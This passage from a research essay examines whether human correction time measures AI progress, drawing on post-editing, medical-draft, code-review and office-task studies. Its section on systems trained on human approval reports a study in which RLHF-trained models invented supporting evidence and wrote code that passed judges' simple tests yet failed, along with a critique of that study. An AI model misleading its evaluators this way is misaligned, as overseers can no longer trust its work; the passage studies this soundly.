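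Professionals who already know the task may have less to gain. *Learning Advanced Post-editing* (Alabau, Carl and colleagues, 2016) followed five translators for six weeks, four of whom had post-edited before. Each corrected Spanish machine translations of 24 English news texts of about 1,000 words. They used ordinary post-editing for half the texts and, for the other half, an interactive mode that updated its prediction of the rest of the sentence after almost every keystroke.

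The translators didn't get faster at ordinary post-editing. In the interactive mode, they were slower at first but improved because they learned to stop typing over useful suggestions. The researchers projected that the interactive mode would become the faster one between the sixth and seventh weeks. That projection is shaky because it extends a straight line through only four weeks of data and counts only time at the keyboard.

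The researchers left out the first and last weeks because the translators worked in the agency's office then instead of at home. They were slower there, perhaps because of the eye tracker, delays in the software and the unfamiliar setting. One text in the last week was also unusually hard. If those weeks had been included, the change of workplace could have hidden much of what the translators had learned.

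#### Learning the task or learning the system

The five professionals mostly had to learn a new tool. The students correcting patents had to learn several things at once, including the subject, the software and the engine's recurring mistakes. An editor who knows that an engine tends to turn the German "Billionen" into "billion" will check every such figure immediately. That knowledge stops helping when the company switches to an engine with different weaknesses, but skill at comparing a draft with its source remains useful.

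As editors gain general skill, they correct the output of every later engine faster, and the company may credit the engines for it. Knowledge of one engine also reduces correction time, but some of that gain disappears when the company switches engines, so the new engine looks worse in its first weeks than it is. To measure this effect, a company could have experienced editors alternate between their usual engine and an unfamiliar one of similar quality. If they are slower with the unfamiliar one at first but catch up, the initial gap is roughly the time saved by knowing the usual engine.

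#### Two years of training

In *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development*, Lesznyák (2026) tested master's students on the same task at the beginning and end of their studies. The students aimed for publishable quality.

| | First test | Second test | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 students post-editing | 39.8 minutes | 36.2 minutes | −9% | 0.112 |
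| 8 students translating from scratch | 52.6 minutes | 44.8 minutes | −15% | 0.082 |

Neither change is statistically significant, nor is the difference between the two groups' gains. With so few students, the test could easily have missed a real gain of 9 percent. Some students may also have remembered the text. Because of the pandemic, some students had to do the task at home while others did it in a classroom.

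Lesznyák suggests that the gain in post-editing was small because the programme had no post-editing course and because much of what makes post-editing fast doesn't have to be learned. A draft saves typing from the first day, but the editor must always compare it with the source and decide what to change. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the rapid gains on patents. Those students worked with the same kind of text and the same software for several days in a row, while the master's students returned to their task after a long gap.

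The master's students improved more in quality than in speed. Post-editors made significantly fewer errors overall in the second test, mainly because their language was more fluent, but they made significantly more terminology errors. Their correction times alone would not have shown either change. Lesznyák suggests that the rise in terminology errors may reflect poor online sources or too little awareness of the machine's weaknesses.

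Experience can also add work. *Investigating post-editing* (Stasimioti and Sosoni, 2021) compared experienced and novice translators working from English into Greek. The experienced translators tended to overcorrect neural machine translation drafts and made more redundant edits. The novices had a more positive attitude to post-editing, but this didn't seem to reduce the time or mental effort they spent.

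The rapid gains of the first few days probably explain very little of the decline Translated reported, because its freelancers averaged about 15,000 edits, while the students correcting patents handled about 157 sentences each. Slow learning over thousands of sentences could matter more, but these experiments were too short to detect it.

### Pay and deadlines

The American Translators Association's *rethinking payments* describes three ways agencies pay for post-editing. Some pay for time. Others apply a fixed discount to the normal price per word, treating every machine draft like a stored translation of a similar sentence. A third method bases payment on edit distance. The last two methods have competed for years. In *wanted fair and simple compensation* (2011), MemSource, the software company now called Phrase, contrasted its own use of edit distance with flat discounts that some clients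 had set after testing translators' productivity.

#### A flat discount rewards speed

With a flat discount, the price is fixed before the translator opens the text:

> hourly earnings = price per word × words per hour

Suppose post-editing pays 60 percent of the normal price. At the 66 percent average speed-up that Terribile found, the translator earns about the same per hour as before (0.60 × 1.66 = 1.00). From English to Swedish, where post-editing was 7 percent slower than translating from scratch, hourly earnings fall by 44 percent. The translator can recover the loss only by working faster, most easily by checking less.

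Under this system, translators earn nothing extra for looking something up. At an invented price of 10 cents per word, they earn 60 cents for the six-word sentence about the investment fund. A translator who spends 42 seconds finding and correcting "billion" earns at a rate of $51 an hour, while one who reads the sentence for 6 seconds and approves it earns at a rate of $360. Translators have reasons to resist this incentive, including professional pride and the risk of losing a client. But checking always takes unpaid time, and a missed error may never lead to a complaint.

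Published figures for the post-editing discount are unreliable. Boing Boing's *Translators are losing jobs to AI that produces "consistently mediocre results"* (2026) puts post-editing rates at 50 to 70 percent of what human translation used to pay. But it also gives prices of 5 to 15 cents per word for post-editing and 15 to 30 for human translation, which would put the rates closer to 33 to 50 percent.

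#### Edit distance rewards changes

Paying by edit distance reverses the incentive, because translators earn more by changing more. Rewording a good sentence is quick and pays well, while looking up a doubtful figure may lead to one small correction or none. In the earlier example, fixing three wrong endings took 9 seconds and correcting "billion" took 42. At the same rate per changed word, fixing the endings pays 14 times as much per second. Translators therefore have a reason to make visible changes and neglect errors that take research to find. wxrks' *edit distance and translation effort*, from another software company, acknowledges that such payment models can reward or penalize translators' behaviour.

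If a company switched from paying translators a flat discounted rate to paying them by edit distance, its records could show more editing and longer correction times even though the drafts were the same. Hourly pay removes the incentives to edit too little or too much, but it gives translators a reason to work slowly.

#### What translators report

Sakamoto, Van Laar and colleagues surveyed members of Britain's Institute of Translation and Interpreting in 2024 for *Translators' Work-Related Quality of Life* (2025) and analysed 381 responses. Just over a quarter of respondents felt fairly paid. Those who did more post-editing tended to find their pay less fair and to feel less control over their work. In a survey by the company GTS Translation, 49 percent of translators said that AI and post-editing had influenced pricing expectations significantly, and another 37 percent said somewhat.

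These surveys show dissatisfaction and pressure on prices, but not that low pay makes people check less. The type of client may explain part of the link between post-editing and perceived unfair pay. In the British survey, translators with more direct clients considered their pay fairer and were also less willing to post-edit. A sense of unfairness also doesn't prove that the work takes longer than the price allows, since Lesznyák notes that translators often perceive post-editing as slow and inefficient when objective measurements suggest the opposite. A fair test would randomly assign payment methods to translators working on the same drafts and record their times and the errors they left.

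Deadlines raise the same problem. Terribile describes an industry that demands ever-faster turnaround, and Sakamoto and colleagues cite reports of growing time pressure. A translator given half a day for a full day's work has to skip something, and the shorter editing time will make the draft look better than it was. If the translator works into the night instead, fatigue may also affect the result.

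### Noise and drift

Like editors' tolerance for a machine's wording, these influences distort a long trend only if they change over the years. Noise consists of differences that raise the measured time about as often as they lower it, or that affect every year in a similar way apart from chance variation. Drift is a lasting change in one direction. More data reduces the chance variation:

> typical chance error of an average = spread of single values ÷ √(number of independent values)

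Zouhar and colleagues told their post-editors to take breaks only between documents, but some got distracted in the middle of one. If such interruptions and other chance differences give the times a standard deviation of 5 seconds per word, the typical chance error in the average is about 0.5 seconds per word over 99 independent segments and 0.005 over a million.

Segments from the same translator share that person's usual speed, so a million segments from 100 translators give only 100 independent values for how fast translators usually work. Sarti and colleagues found that speed differences between editors persisted across the stages of their highlighting experiment, so timing the same people for longer won't make them representative of the profession.

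The same influence can be noise in one company and drift in another.

| Influence | Noise if | Drift if | Effect of the drift on measured time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Working hours stay the same | Working days get longer | Up or down |
| Interruptions | They stay equally common | They become less common | Down |
| General experience | Newcomers keep replacing experienced editors | The workforce becomes more experienced | Usually down |
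| Knowledge of one engine | Editors switch engines at a steady rate | Most editors keep the same engine for years | Down, then up after a switch |
| Flat discounts | The discount stays the same | The discount grows | Down, if editors check less |
| Pay by edit distance | Its share of jobs stays the same | More jobs use it | Up |
| Deadlines | They stay equally tight | They become tighter | Down, if editors check less |

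The downward drifts look like progress in AI, and even a small one can add up. If practice alone made the average editor 3 percent faster each year, correction time would fall from 3.5 seconds per word to 2.8 in seven years. This drop would be almost half of the decline that Translated reported, and it would make any date projected from the trend earlier.

Translators plausibly grew more familiar with post-editing over those years. Post-editing became common around 2016, and Sakamoto and colleagues found that translators with less than ten years' experience were more willing to do it. Falling prices are harder to connect with the decline, because the series ended in 2022 and most freelancers in a European industry survey reported price drops for the first time in 2024. Prices for post-editing may have fallen sooner.

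Companies could check for some of these drifts with records they probably already have. If translators with three years of post-editing experience in 2022 were faster than translators with three years of experience in 2015, greater experience can't be the reason. Comparing only jobs with the same payment method, price and deadline would limit the influence of pay and time pressure.

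## Errors that correctors do not notice

Even among translators with the same experience, pay and deadlines, a short correction time can mean either a good draft or a poor check. In the earlier example, a translator who overlooks "billion" reads the sentence and approves it, so the record looks the same as it would for a perfect draft.

### A model of checking

A simple model separates the two possibilities. The corrector reads the whole draft, then spends extra time only on the errors they notice:

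> correction time = reading time + the sum, over all errors, of (chance of noticing the error × time to fix it)
>
> residual errors = the sum, over all errors, of (1 − chance of noticing the error)

In this invented example, a corrector checks 1,000 words from each of two systems, spending 1,000 seconds on reading and 20 seconds on each fix.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 50 | 40 |
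| Share noticed | 80% | 50% |
| Errors fixed | 40 | 20 |
| Correction time | 1,000 + 40 × 20 = 1,800 seconds | 1,000 + 20 × 20 = 1,400 seconds |
| Residual errors | 10 | 20 |

System B's draft is better, but the client receives twice as many errors. If the corrector had still noticed 80 percent of the errors in the draft, the job would have taken 1,640 seconds and left 8 errors. The better draft alone would have saved 9 percent of the time, compared with the recorded 22 percent.

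Since the errors fixed are the draft's errors minus the residual ones, the time saved has two parts:

> time saved = time per fix × (fall in draft errors + rise in residual errors)

Here that is 20 × (10 + 10) = 400 seconds, so half the saving comes from a better draft and half from errors the corrector missed. Correction time alone doesn't reveal this split. A corrector would also take 1,400 seconds if they noticed all the errors in a draft with 20, leaving none, or only 20 of the errors in a draft with 100, leaving 80.

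Overlooking a larger share of errors doesn't always make the final text worse. If the corrector noticed 75 percent of System B's errors, 10 would remain, the same number as with System A. If the corrector noticed more than 75 percent, fewer would remain than with System A.

The model leaves out time spent on passages that turn out to be correct and on unnecessary changes. It also treats reading time as fixed, although a careless corrector probably notices fewer errors and also reads faster. Careless checking would then shorten the recorded time even more than in the example.

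### Error counts before and after review

The translation company Translated has published error counts that fit System A. Its machine translations contain about 50 errors per thousand words. A top translator's review reduces that to about 10, and a second professional's review reduces it to 5. The first reviewer removes 80 percent of the errors, and the second removes only half of the rest.

If every error were equally easy to notice, a second reviewer as good as the first would leave 2 errors, not 5. The errors that survive one review are probably harder to spot, though the second reviewer may also check less closely, and either reviewer may introduce new errors. The company expects that drafts with 10 errors per thousand words would have 2 after the same double review. By that forecast, reviewers would remove 80 percent of the errors in these better drafts, compared with 90 percent now.

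The company's statement that delivered quality has stayed about the same is a good answer to the worry about careless checking. If the final text still has 10 errors per thousand words, any drop in the number of fixes comes from better drafts, even if translators catch a smaller share of errors than before. Suppose drafts went from 80 errors to 50 while the final text kept 10. Translators would have gone from catching 88 percent of errors to catching 80 percent, but they would have made 30 fewer fixes because the drafts had 30 fewer errors. The announcement doesn't give yearly counts of the remaining errors, so outsiders can't check how stable they were.

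### Planted errors

Researchers can plant errors in a text to measure how often correctors notice them. Sarti and colleagues did this in the highlighting experiment *QE4PE*, in which 24 professionals corrected machine translations of English social media posts and biomedical abstracts into Italian or Dutch. Six other professionals had corrected the texts beforehand to supply one set of highlights, and twelve more judged quality.

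The 24 editors worked in four groups of six. One group saw plain text. The others saw highlights on words that earlier editors had consistently changed, that an error-detection model had flagged, or for which the translation system's uncertainty was high. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors in the drafts, and the table shows the share of editors who edited them.

| Planted error | No highlights | With highlights, range across three groups |
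|---|---|---|
| Added text | 100% | 50–100% |
| Title translated literally | 83% | 100% |
| Wrong number | 67% | 83% |
| Missing negation | 50% | 33–50% |
| Two numbers swapped | 17% | 33–67% |
| Four wrong acronyms | 0–17% | 17–58% |
| All 13 errors | 44% | 60–63% |

Without highlights, professionals did not correct more than half of the planted errors. They most often missed errors like "billion". A swapped number or a wrong acronym reads well, so a corrector can catch it only by checking the source text.

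The benefit of highlights is less certain. Each group had only three editors per language, so one person's habits could noticeably shift a result. The highlights based on earlier edits didn't mark one of the wrong acronyms in either language. The group that saw those highlights still corrected it 58 percent of the time, while nobody in the plain-text group did. Highlights elsewhere in the text may have made the editors more alert, or that group may have been more careful to begin with.

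The final texts received similar overall quality scores with and without highlights. Faster editors didn't improve the drafts noticeably less than slower ones, but this is only limited evidence that they weren't skipping errors, because the same overall scores hardly reflected the difference in planted errors.

The quality judges also counted errors in a random sample of 148 segments. Editing without highlights reduced the total from 150 to 98 in Italian and from 134 to 101 in Dutch. If these segments were of average length, the drafts had about 48 and 43 errors per thousand words, close to Translated's figure of 50, but the corrected texts still had 31 and 32, compared with Translated's 10. This gap shows that the count of remaining errors depends heavily on who counts them and how. It doesn't show that Translated's figure is wrong, because the texts were chosen to be difficult, the editing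 program had no glossary or spellchecker, and the judges counted problems of style.

Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, found that correctors noticed a larger share of the errors, but highlights again had a large effect. Eight experienced translators corrected Dutch drafts of eight English texts, each about 200 words long. Each draft contained two planted critical errors. The translators fixed 62.5 percent of these errors in plain text, about 91 percent with either of two kinds of highlights, and 84 percent with highlights that also offered a correction. The paper's error counts don't match these percentages, but the percentages fit the design, which gave the translators 32 chances to fix an error in each condition. The result is a best case for highlights, because the researchers marked by hand every planted error that the software had failed to flag.

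Highlights led translators to fix about 0.6 more planted errors per text, but working speed and overall quality scores did not differ significantly between the conditions. At 20 seconds per fix, the extra corrections would add 11 seconds to a job of roughly 12 minutes. An experiment with eight people could not detect a difference of less than 2 percent. Correction time reflects how long an error takes to fix, so a missing "not" adds very little to it, even though it can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

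The translators couldn't tell how much they had missed, either. Five of the eight thought highlights made no difference to the errors they found, and most of the editors in *QE4PE* said much the same. So asking correctors whether they checked thoroughly is a poor substitute for testing them.

### Do people miss more errors in fluent drafts?

Planting errors in drafts can show that people overlook some, but not whether they overlook more as systems improve. The closest test of this repeated a 2014 experiment on college students, using drafts from Google's neural translation system instead of its older statistical one. The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the neural drafts, possibly because neural systems make errors that look like a human translator's, although they found the work about as demanding. The finished translations still had fewer errors because the drafts had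 fewer to begin with.

Students also missed about half the errors in an experiment with DeepL, another neural system. In *Source or Target First?*, Volkart, Girletti and colleagues had 20 master's students correct DeepL's French or Italian translation of a 540-word news article. Professors had marked 52 errors in the French version and 42 in the Italian. The students fixed only about half of these, but they also made roughly 25 changes per 540 words to passages the professors had not marked, so an edit count would have come close to the number of marked errors.

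For some segments, the interface showed the translation first and hid the English until the student clicked a button. Students spent an average of 58 seconds on each of these segments before looking at the English, and some finished editing before they looked. Someone who works this way can repair clumsy wording but has little chance of noticing that a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning.

Showing the English first didn't help, though. Students fixed 50.5 percent of the errors that way and 50.0 percent in the other condition, and took about the same time in both. Reading the source evidently isn't enough if people don't compare it closely with the translation. In the DeepL experiment, a single professor per language decided what counted as an error. Both experiments used students, so the 50 percent figure shouldn't be applied to professionals.

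In the larger experiments with professionals, by Sanchez-Torron and Koehn and by Merali, better systems usually made the work faster and the final texts better, which is good evidence that System B isn't typical.

Light editing can also mean that a draft is good. For *skLEP* (2025), a Slovak benchmark built partly by machine translation, native speakers checked the translations and edited less than 5 percent of the samples. In a small audit, only one of the translations they had left unchanged was inaccurate.

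### Doctors and flawed drafts

Doctors checking AI drafts face a similar problem, with higher stakes. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to messages from fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two missed emergencies. One of these patients had signs of a possible blood clot, and the other was a child with a dangerous complication of diabetes, which the draft treated as a stomach bug.

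According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed, on average, two thirds of the four flawed drafts. At least 13 physicians missed the error in each draft, and only one caught all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35 to 45 percent of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65 percent missed each error, at least a fifth must have changed something else in the message and left the error in place. An edit therefore does not prove that someone checked the content.

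Ninety percent of the physicians trusted the drafts, and 80 percent agreed that the drafts reduced mental workload. Biro and colleagues suggest that people become less vigilant as a system becomes more reliable, because most of what they check is fine. If so, people would become less likely to notice each error as systems improve, and correction time would fall faster than the number of errors. The experiment can't confirm this, because it didn't vary how many drafts were flawed. All the physicians also worked from drafts, so it is unclear how many would have made the same mistakes writing their own replies. A physician unaware of the latest vaccination guidance, for instance, might have given the outdated advice anyway.

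Results from other medical drafts are more encouraging. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions, but these were probably unimportant, since the same physicians left out the same items 58 percent of the time when they wrote the notes by hand.

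*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after people reviewed speech-recognition notes. It warns that omissions may be especially hard to notice, since the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the page. This fits the results of Biro and colleagues, in which only five of 20 physicians noticed that the reply about the sick child left out the diabetic emergency.

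### Systems trained on human approval

A system could also become better at producing errors that people don't notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Usually a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate the raters and supplies the ratings during training.

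One language model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, while the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges didn't know whether a model had produced an output before or after the training.

The training raised the judges' approval rate by 6 to 9 percentage points for the questions and by 14 points for the programs, but correctness hardly changed. When outputs were wrong both before and after training, the judges accepted more of the later ones. In one of the two question-answering setups, they accepted 65 percent instead of 41 percent. The trained models invented supporting evidence or wrote programs that passed the judges' simple tests but failed on harder cases. As correctors, these judges would have fixed less and finished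 sooner, even though the drafts were no better.

Later work has weakened this evidence. In an ICLR Blogposts article, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code for *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They found that the training had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were impossible to answer, and that the reward model never saw the stories. The language model could therefore only learn to sound right. They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and they saw no sign that it had learned to mislead the reward model.

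The critics repeated only one of the three setups and did not use human judges. The programming result may be more reliable. The training had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect, as they write in the forum version of their critique, *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*.

In a reply included in the same forum post, the original authors argue that many developers cut long texts to save computation, and that withholding the story imitates real reviewers, who don't have time to check long documents. The reply doesn't justify the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, since a competent developer would try to supply the missing text. But it describes a real risk in post-editing. A translator who never looks at the source, like the reward model without the story, can judge only how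 convincing the text sounds.

Unnoticed errors could affect translation systems that learn from their users' corrections, as ModernMT does. When a translator overlooks an error, the system receives the faulty sentence as an approved translation. Over time it could keep repeating the errors that translators miss while making fewer of those they catch. Correction time would then fall faster than the error rate. None of the experiments here measured whether this happens.

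### Auditing the final text

The natural reply to all this is to audit the finished texts. If a company knows how many errors remain, it can add the time that fixing them would have taken:

> adjusted time = correction time + residual errors × time per fix

System A's adjusted time is 1,800 + 10 × 20 = 2,000 seconds, and System B's is 1,400 + 20 × 20 = 1,800. The saving shrinks from 22 percent to 10 percent, and all of it now comes from the 10 errors that System B avoided. These adjusted times are approximate, because the errors people miss may take longer than average to fix.

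A company would need to audit only a sample. If errors occur independently, two years' counts will typically differ by at least twice the margin of chance error when each sample is this large:

> thousands of words per year = 4 × (first error rate + second error rate) ÷ (difference between the rates)²

| Change in errors per thousand words | Words to audit each year |
|---|---|
| From 10 to 20 | 1,200 |
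| From 10 to 11 | 84,000 |
| From 0.1 to 0.2 | 120,000 |

At one second per word, reading 120,000 words takes 33 hours, which a large company can easily afford. The actual cost is higher because careful auditors read more slowly and look things up, and because errors cluster in the work of particular translators, which means the sample must be larger. The company would also need a separate sample for each language and type of text it wanted to follow. Wen and colleagues note that expert judgments without a time limit are too expensive for training or evaluating models at scale, but checking a yearly trend requires far fewer judgments.

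Rare, dangerous errors are the hardest to monitor. In a pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians evaluated 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted clinic notes and rated each error by the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it. If one note in a thousand contained a dangerous error, the full set would include seven or eight such notes, but a random sample of 356 would have a 70 percent chance of including none.

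Auditors need to count errors by seriousness, because the overall scores in both highlighting experiments did not show that translators had fixed more critical errors. Automatic scoring doesn't solve this problem. In *QE4PE*, scores from a widely used model showed no improvement in the corrected biomedical texts, while human judges found large gains.

Auditors can also overlook the same fluent errors that the original correctors missed. Suppose System A has 10 residual errors and System B has 20. If auditors notice 80 percent of A's errors and 50 percent of B's, they will report 8 for A and 10 for B. B has twice as many residual errors as A, but the auditors will report only 25 percent more.

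Planting errors in ordinary jobs would avoid some of this difficulty, since the company knows how many it planted. If translators catch half of the planted errors and fix 20 real ones, the draft probably had about 40 real errors. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the system's own, so the company would have to update them as the system changes. It would also have to remove any planted errors that translators missed before the text is delivered to the client, and keep translators from learning which jobs contain them, because people who expect a test check more carefully.

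## Correction time in software, medicine and office work

Correction time is harder to define in software than in translation. A translator can check each sentence against the original, but a programmer who receives 500 lines of code from an AI system has no original to compare them with, and a line that looks right can still break something in another file. The programmer has to run the program, read the surrounding code and consider whether the change does what the project needs. This also makes it easier to save time by skipping checks.

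### Code that passes its tests

Software developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which colleagues review before merging it into the shared code. AI benchmarks often grade changes with automated tests instead of review. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the two methods. An AI agent, a model that can edit files and run commands by itself, worked on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and couldn't see the tests, which came from the people who originally completed the tasks.

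The agent passed all the tests in 38 percent of its attempts. METR's staff examined 15 of its pull requests by hand and found that they couldn't merge any of them without changes. They estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one acceptable, while the original developers had taken 1.3 hours to write theirs. The estimate was 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the eleven that had failed. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't implement the main function correctly.

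Correction time can therefore capture work that a test score leaves out, much as editing time in translation captures difficulty that BLEU leaves out. But nobody made these corrections, so the staff guessed how long they would take by comparing each pull request with the human solution. METR calls the guesses very rough. A maintainer (someone who looks after the project) might be faster because they know the code, or slower because they would have to find the problems without a finished solution for comparison.

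In a larger comparison, METR (2026) asked four maintainers to review 296 pull requests written by five AI models, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the pull requests that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. The adjustment was large because the maintainers also reviewed human solutions that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Reviewers will ask for changes to work that someone has already approved, as the Czech editors did with a finished human translation, so correction time won't fall to zero even when the code is good.

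Test scores also rose faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year. If that gap is real, correction time would improve more slowly than one would expect from benchmark scores. METR considers the evidence weak because the gap shrinks when the analysis includes only models that were leading at the time.

### The rest of the working time

A programmer using AI has to ask for a draft, wait for it and sometimes throw it away, whereas in post-editing the draft is ready when the translator opens the segment. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR that timed the whole job. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. They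 reported their own times and recorded their screens.

Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

Correction time alone would have been misleading. The screen recordings show that developers spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. A task that takes 100 minutes by hand would take 119 with AI, and only about 11 of those minutes would count as correction. A manager who timed only the correction would conclude that the AI was doing most of the work. The developers also accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and correction time per line of corrected text can't be calculated for a rejected suggestion because no corrected text remains.

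The size of the slowdown depends on the calculation. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed the public data and got either 19 or 24 percent, according to whether long tasks are given more weight. The figure is 34 percent without a correction for the AI tasks having been slightly harder by chance. The data are also consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere between 3 and 82 percent of the tasks, because no developer did the same task both with and without it.

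These results are from early 2025, and the tools have improved a great deal since. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took 18 percent less time (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and the new ones took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero.

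METR thinks the real savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would have taken 20 without it. The experiment therefore missed the tasks on which AI helped most.

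Timing had also become unreliable, because developers worked on something else while an agent ran. If an agent works for 40 minutes and its user then checks the result for 10, the task takes 10 minutes of attention and 50 minutes by the clock. The 10 minutes matter for correction effort, but someone supervising three agents at once can't easily say which one had their attention.

### When code arrives faster than people can review it

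*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to examine what happens when AI output grows faster than the number of reviewers. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month, and by then it labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored.

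The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

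If this company had tracked human review time per pull request, the average could have fallen simply because more pull requests counted as zero. The same problem arose with the segments that Dell's translators approved without opening.

When people did review, AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month. That time includes nights, weekends and waiting in a queue, so it isn't correction effort in the usual sense. Developers may also have used AI for changes that were harder to review. The AI-authored pull requests received 9 percent more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from extra repairs.

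For the slowest tenth of the company's pull requests, the time from first edit to merge peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. The improvement came from fewer pull requests receiving written human comments and had little to do with the code. Among those that did receive such comments, the corresponding time was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase in volume.

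Lighter review may have done no harm. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these counts miss undiscovered defects.

The unit of measurement matters even more here than in translation. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, a software analytics company. In teams that used AI heavily, review time per pull request was 91 percent higher and the average pull request was 154 percent larger. Review time per changed line was therefore about a quarter lower (1.91 ÷ 2.54 = 0.75). Review in the same teams could be described as much slower or noticeably faster, depending on the unit. The lower time per line could mean cleaner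 code, wordier code or less careful reading. The teams also had 9 percent more bugs, which is a reason not to assume the code was cleaner.

Reviewers' habits seem to be changing for human code as well. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to review pull requests with signs of AI authorship. But comments per thousand lines fell for all pull requests, including those without such signs. Better AI drafts can't explain the drop for code that people wrote themselves, though some of the code without signs of AI was probably written with AI help.

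In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that the growing volume of code to review can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some teams have stopped human review altogether. StrongDM, for example, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Under that rule, human review time is zero regardless of the code's quality.

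### Reviewing and redoing office work

Office documents have no automated tests, so somebody has to read them. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations for OpenAI, with outputs including spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared AI and human versions without knowing which was which, and each comparison took over an hour.

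The study then asked how much time an expert would save by trying the AI first. In the simplest case the expert gets one draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough:

> expected time = drafting time + review time + (1 − success rate) × time by hand

For GPT-5, Lijo gives 404 minutes by hand, 109 for review, about 4.5 for the draft and a success rate of 39 percent:

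> 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

With AI, the expert takes 360 minutes instead of 404, which is 1.12 times as fast. OpenAI's announcement had described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts. We get about that figure if we compare 404 minutes with the 4.5 minutes the draft takes, without counting the expert's review.

The expert could also keep asking for new drafts until one is good enough. With a 39 percent chance each time, this takes 1 ÷ 0.39 = 2.6 drafts on average, or 2.6 × 113.5 = 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast as working by hand. This calculation assumes every draft has the same chance of success. But a model that can't do a particular task will keep failing it, and the expert will spend another 109 minutes reading each failed draft.

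Review sets a limit on the savings. The table uses the one-draft formula and changes only the success rate.

| Success rate | Expected time | Speed compared with working by hand | Share of time spent on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 360 minutes | 1.12 times | 30% |
| 60% | 275 minutes | 1.47 times | 40% |
| 80% | 194 minutes | 2.08 times | 56% |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.56 times | 96% |

Even a perfect system would make the expert less than four times as fast, because the expert wouldn't know it was perfect and would keep checking. As the system improves, checking takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so total time becomes a weaker measure of further improvement. Translated's series has a similar lower limit of one second per word.

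The formula overstates the time that failed drafts add, since most experts would repair a mediocre report instead of starting again. METR's staff estimated that repairing a pull request takes roughly half as long as writing one. If that held for office work, the expected time would be 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 202 = 237 minutes, or 1.7 times as fast as working by hand. The formula also overstates the reliability of review by assuming that the reviewer's verdict is always right. The experts who graded these tasks agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time.

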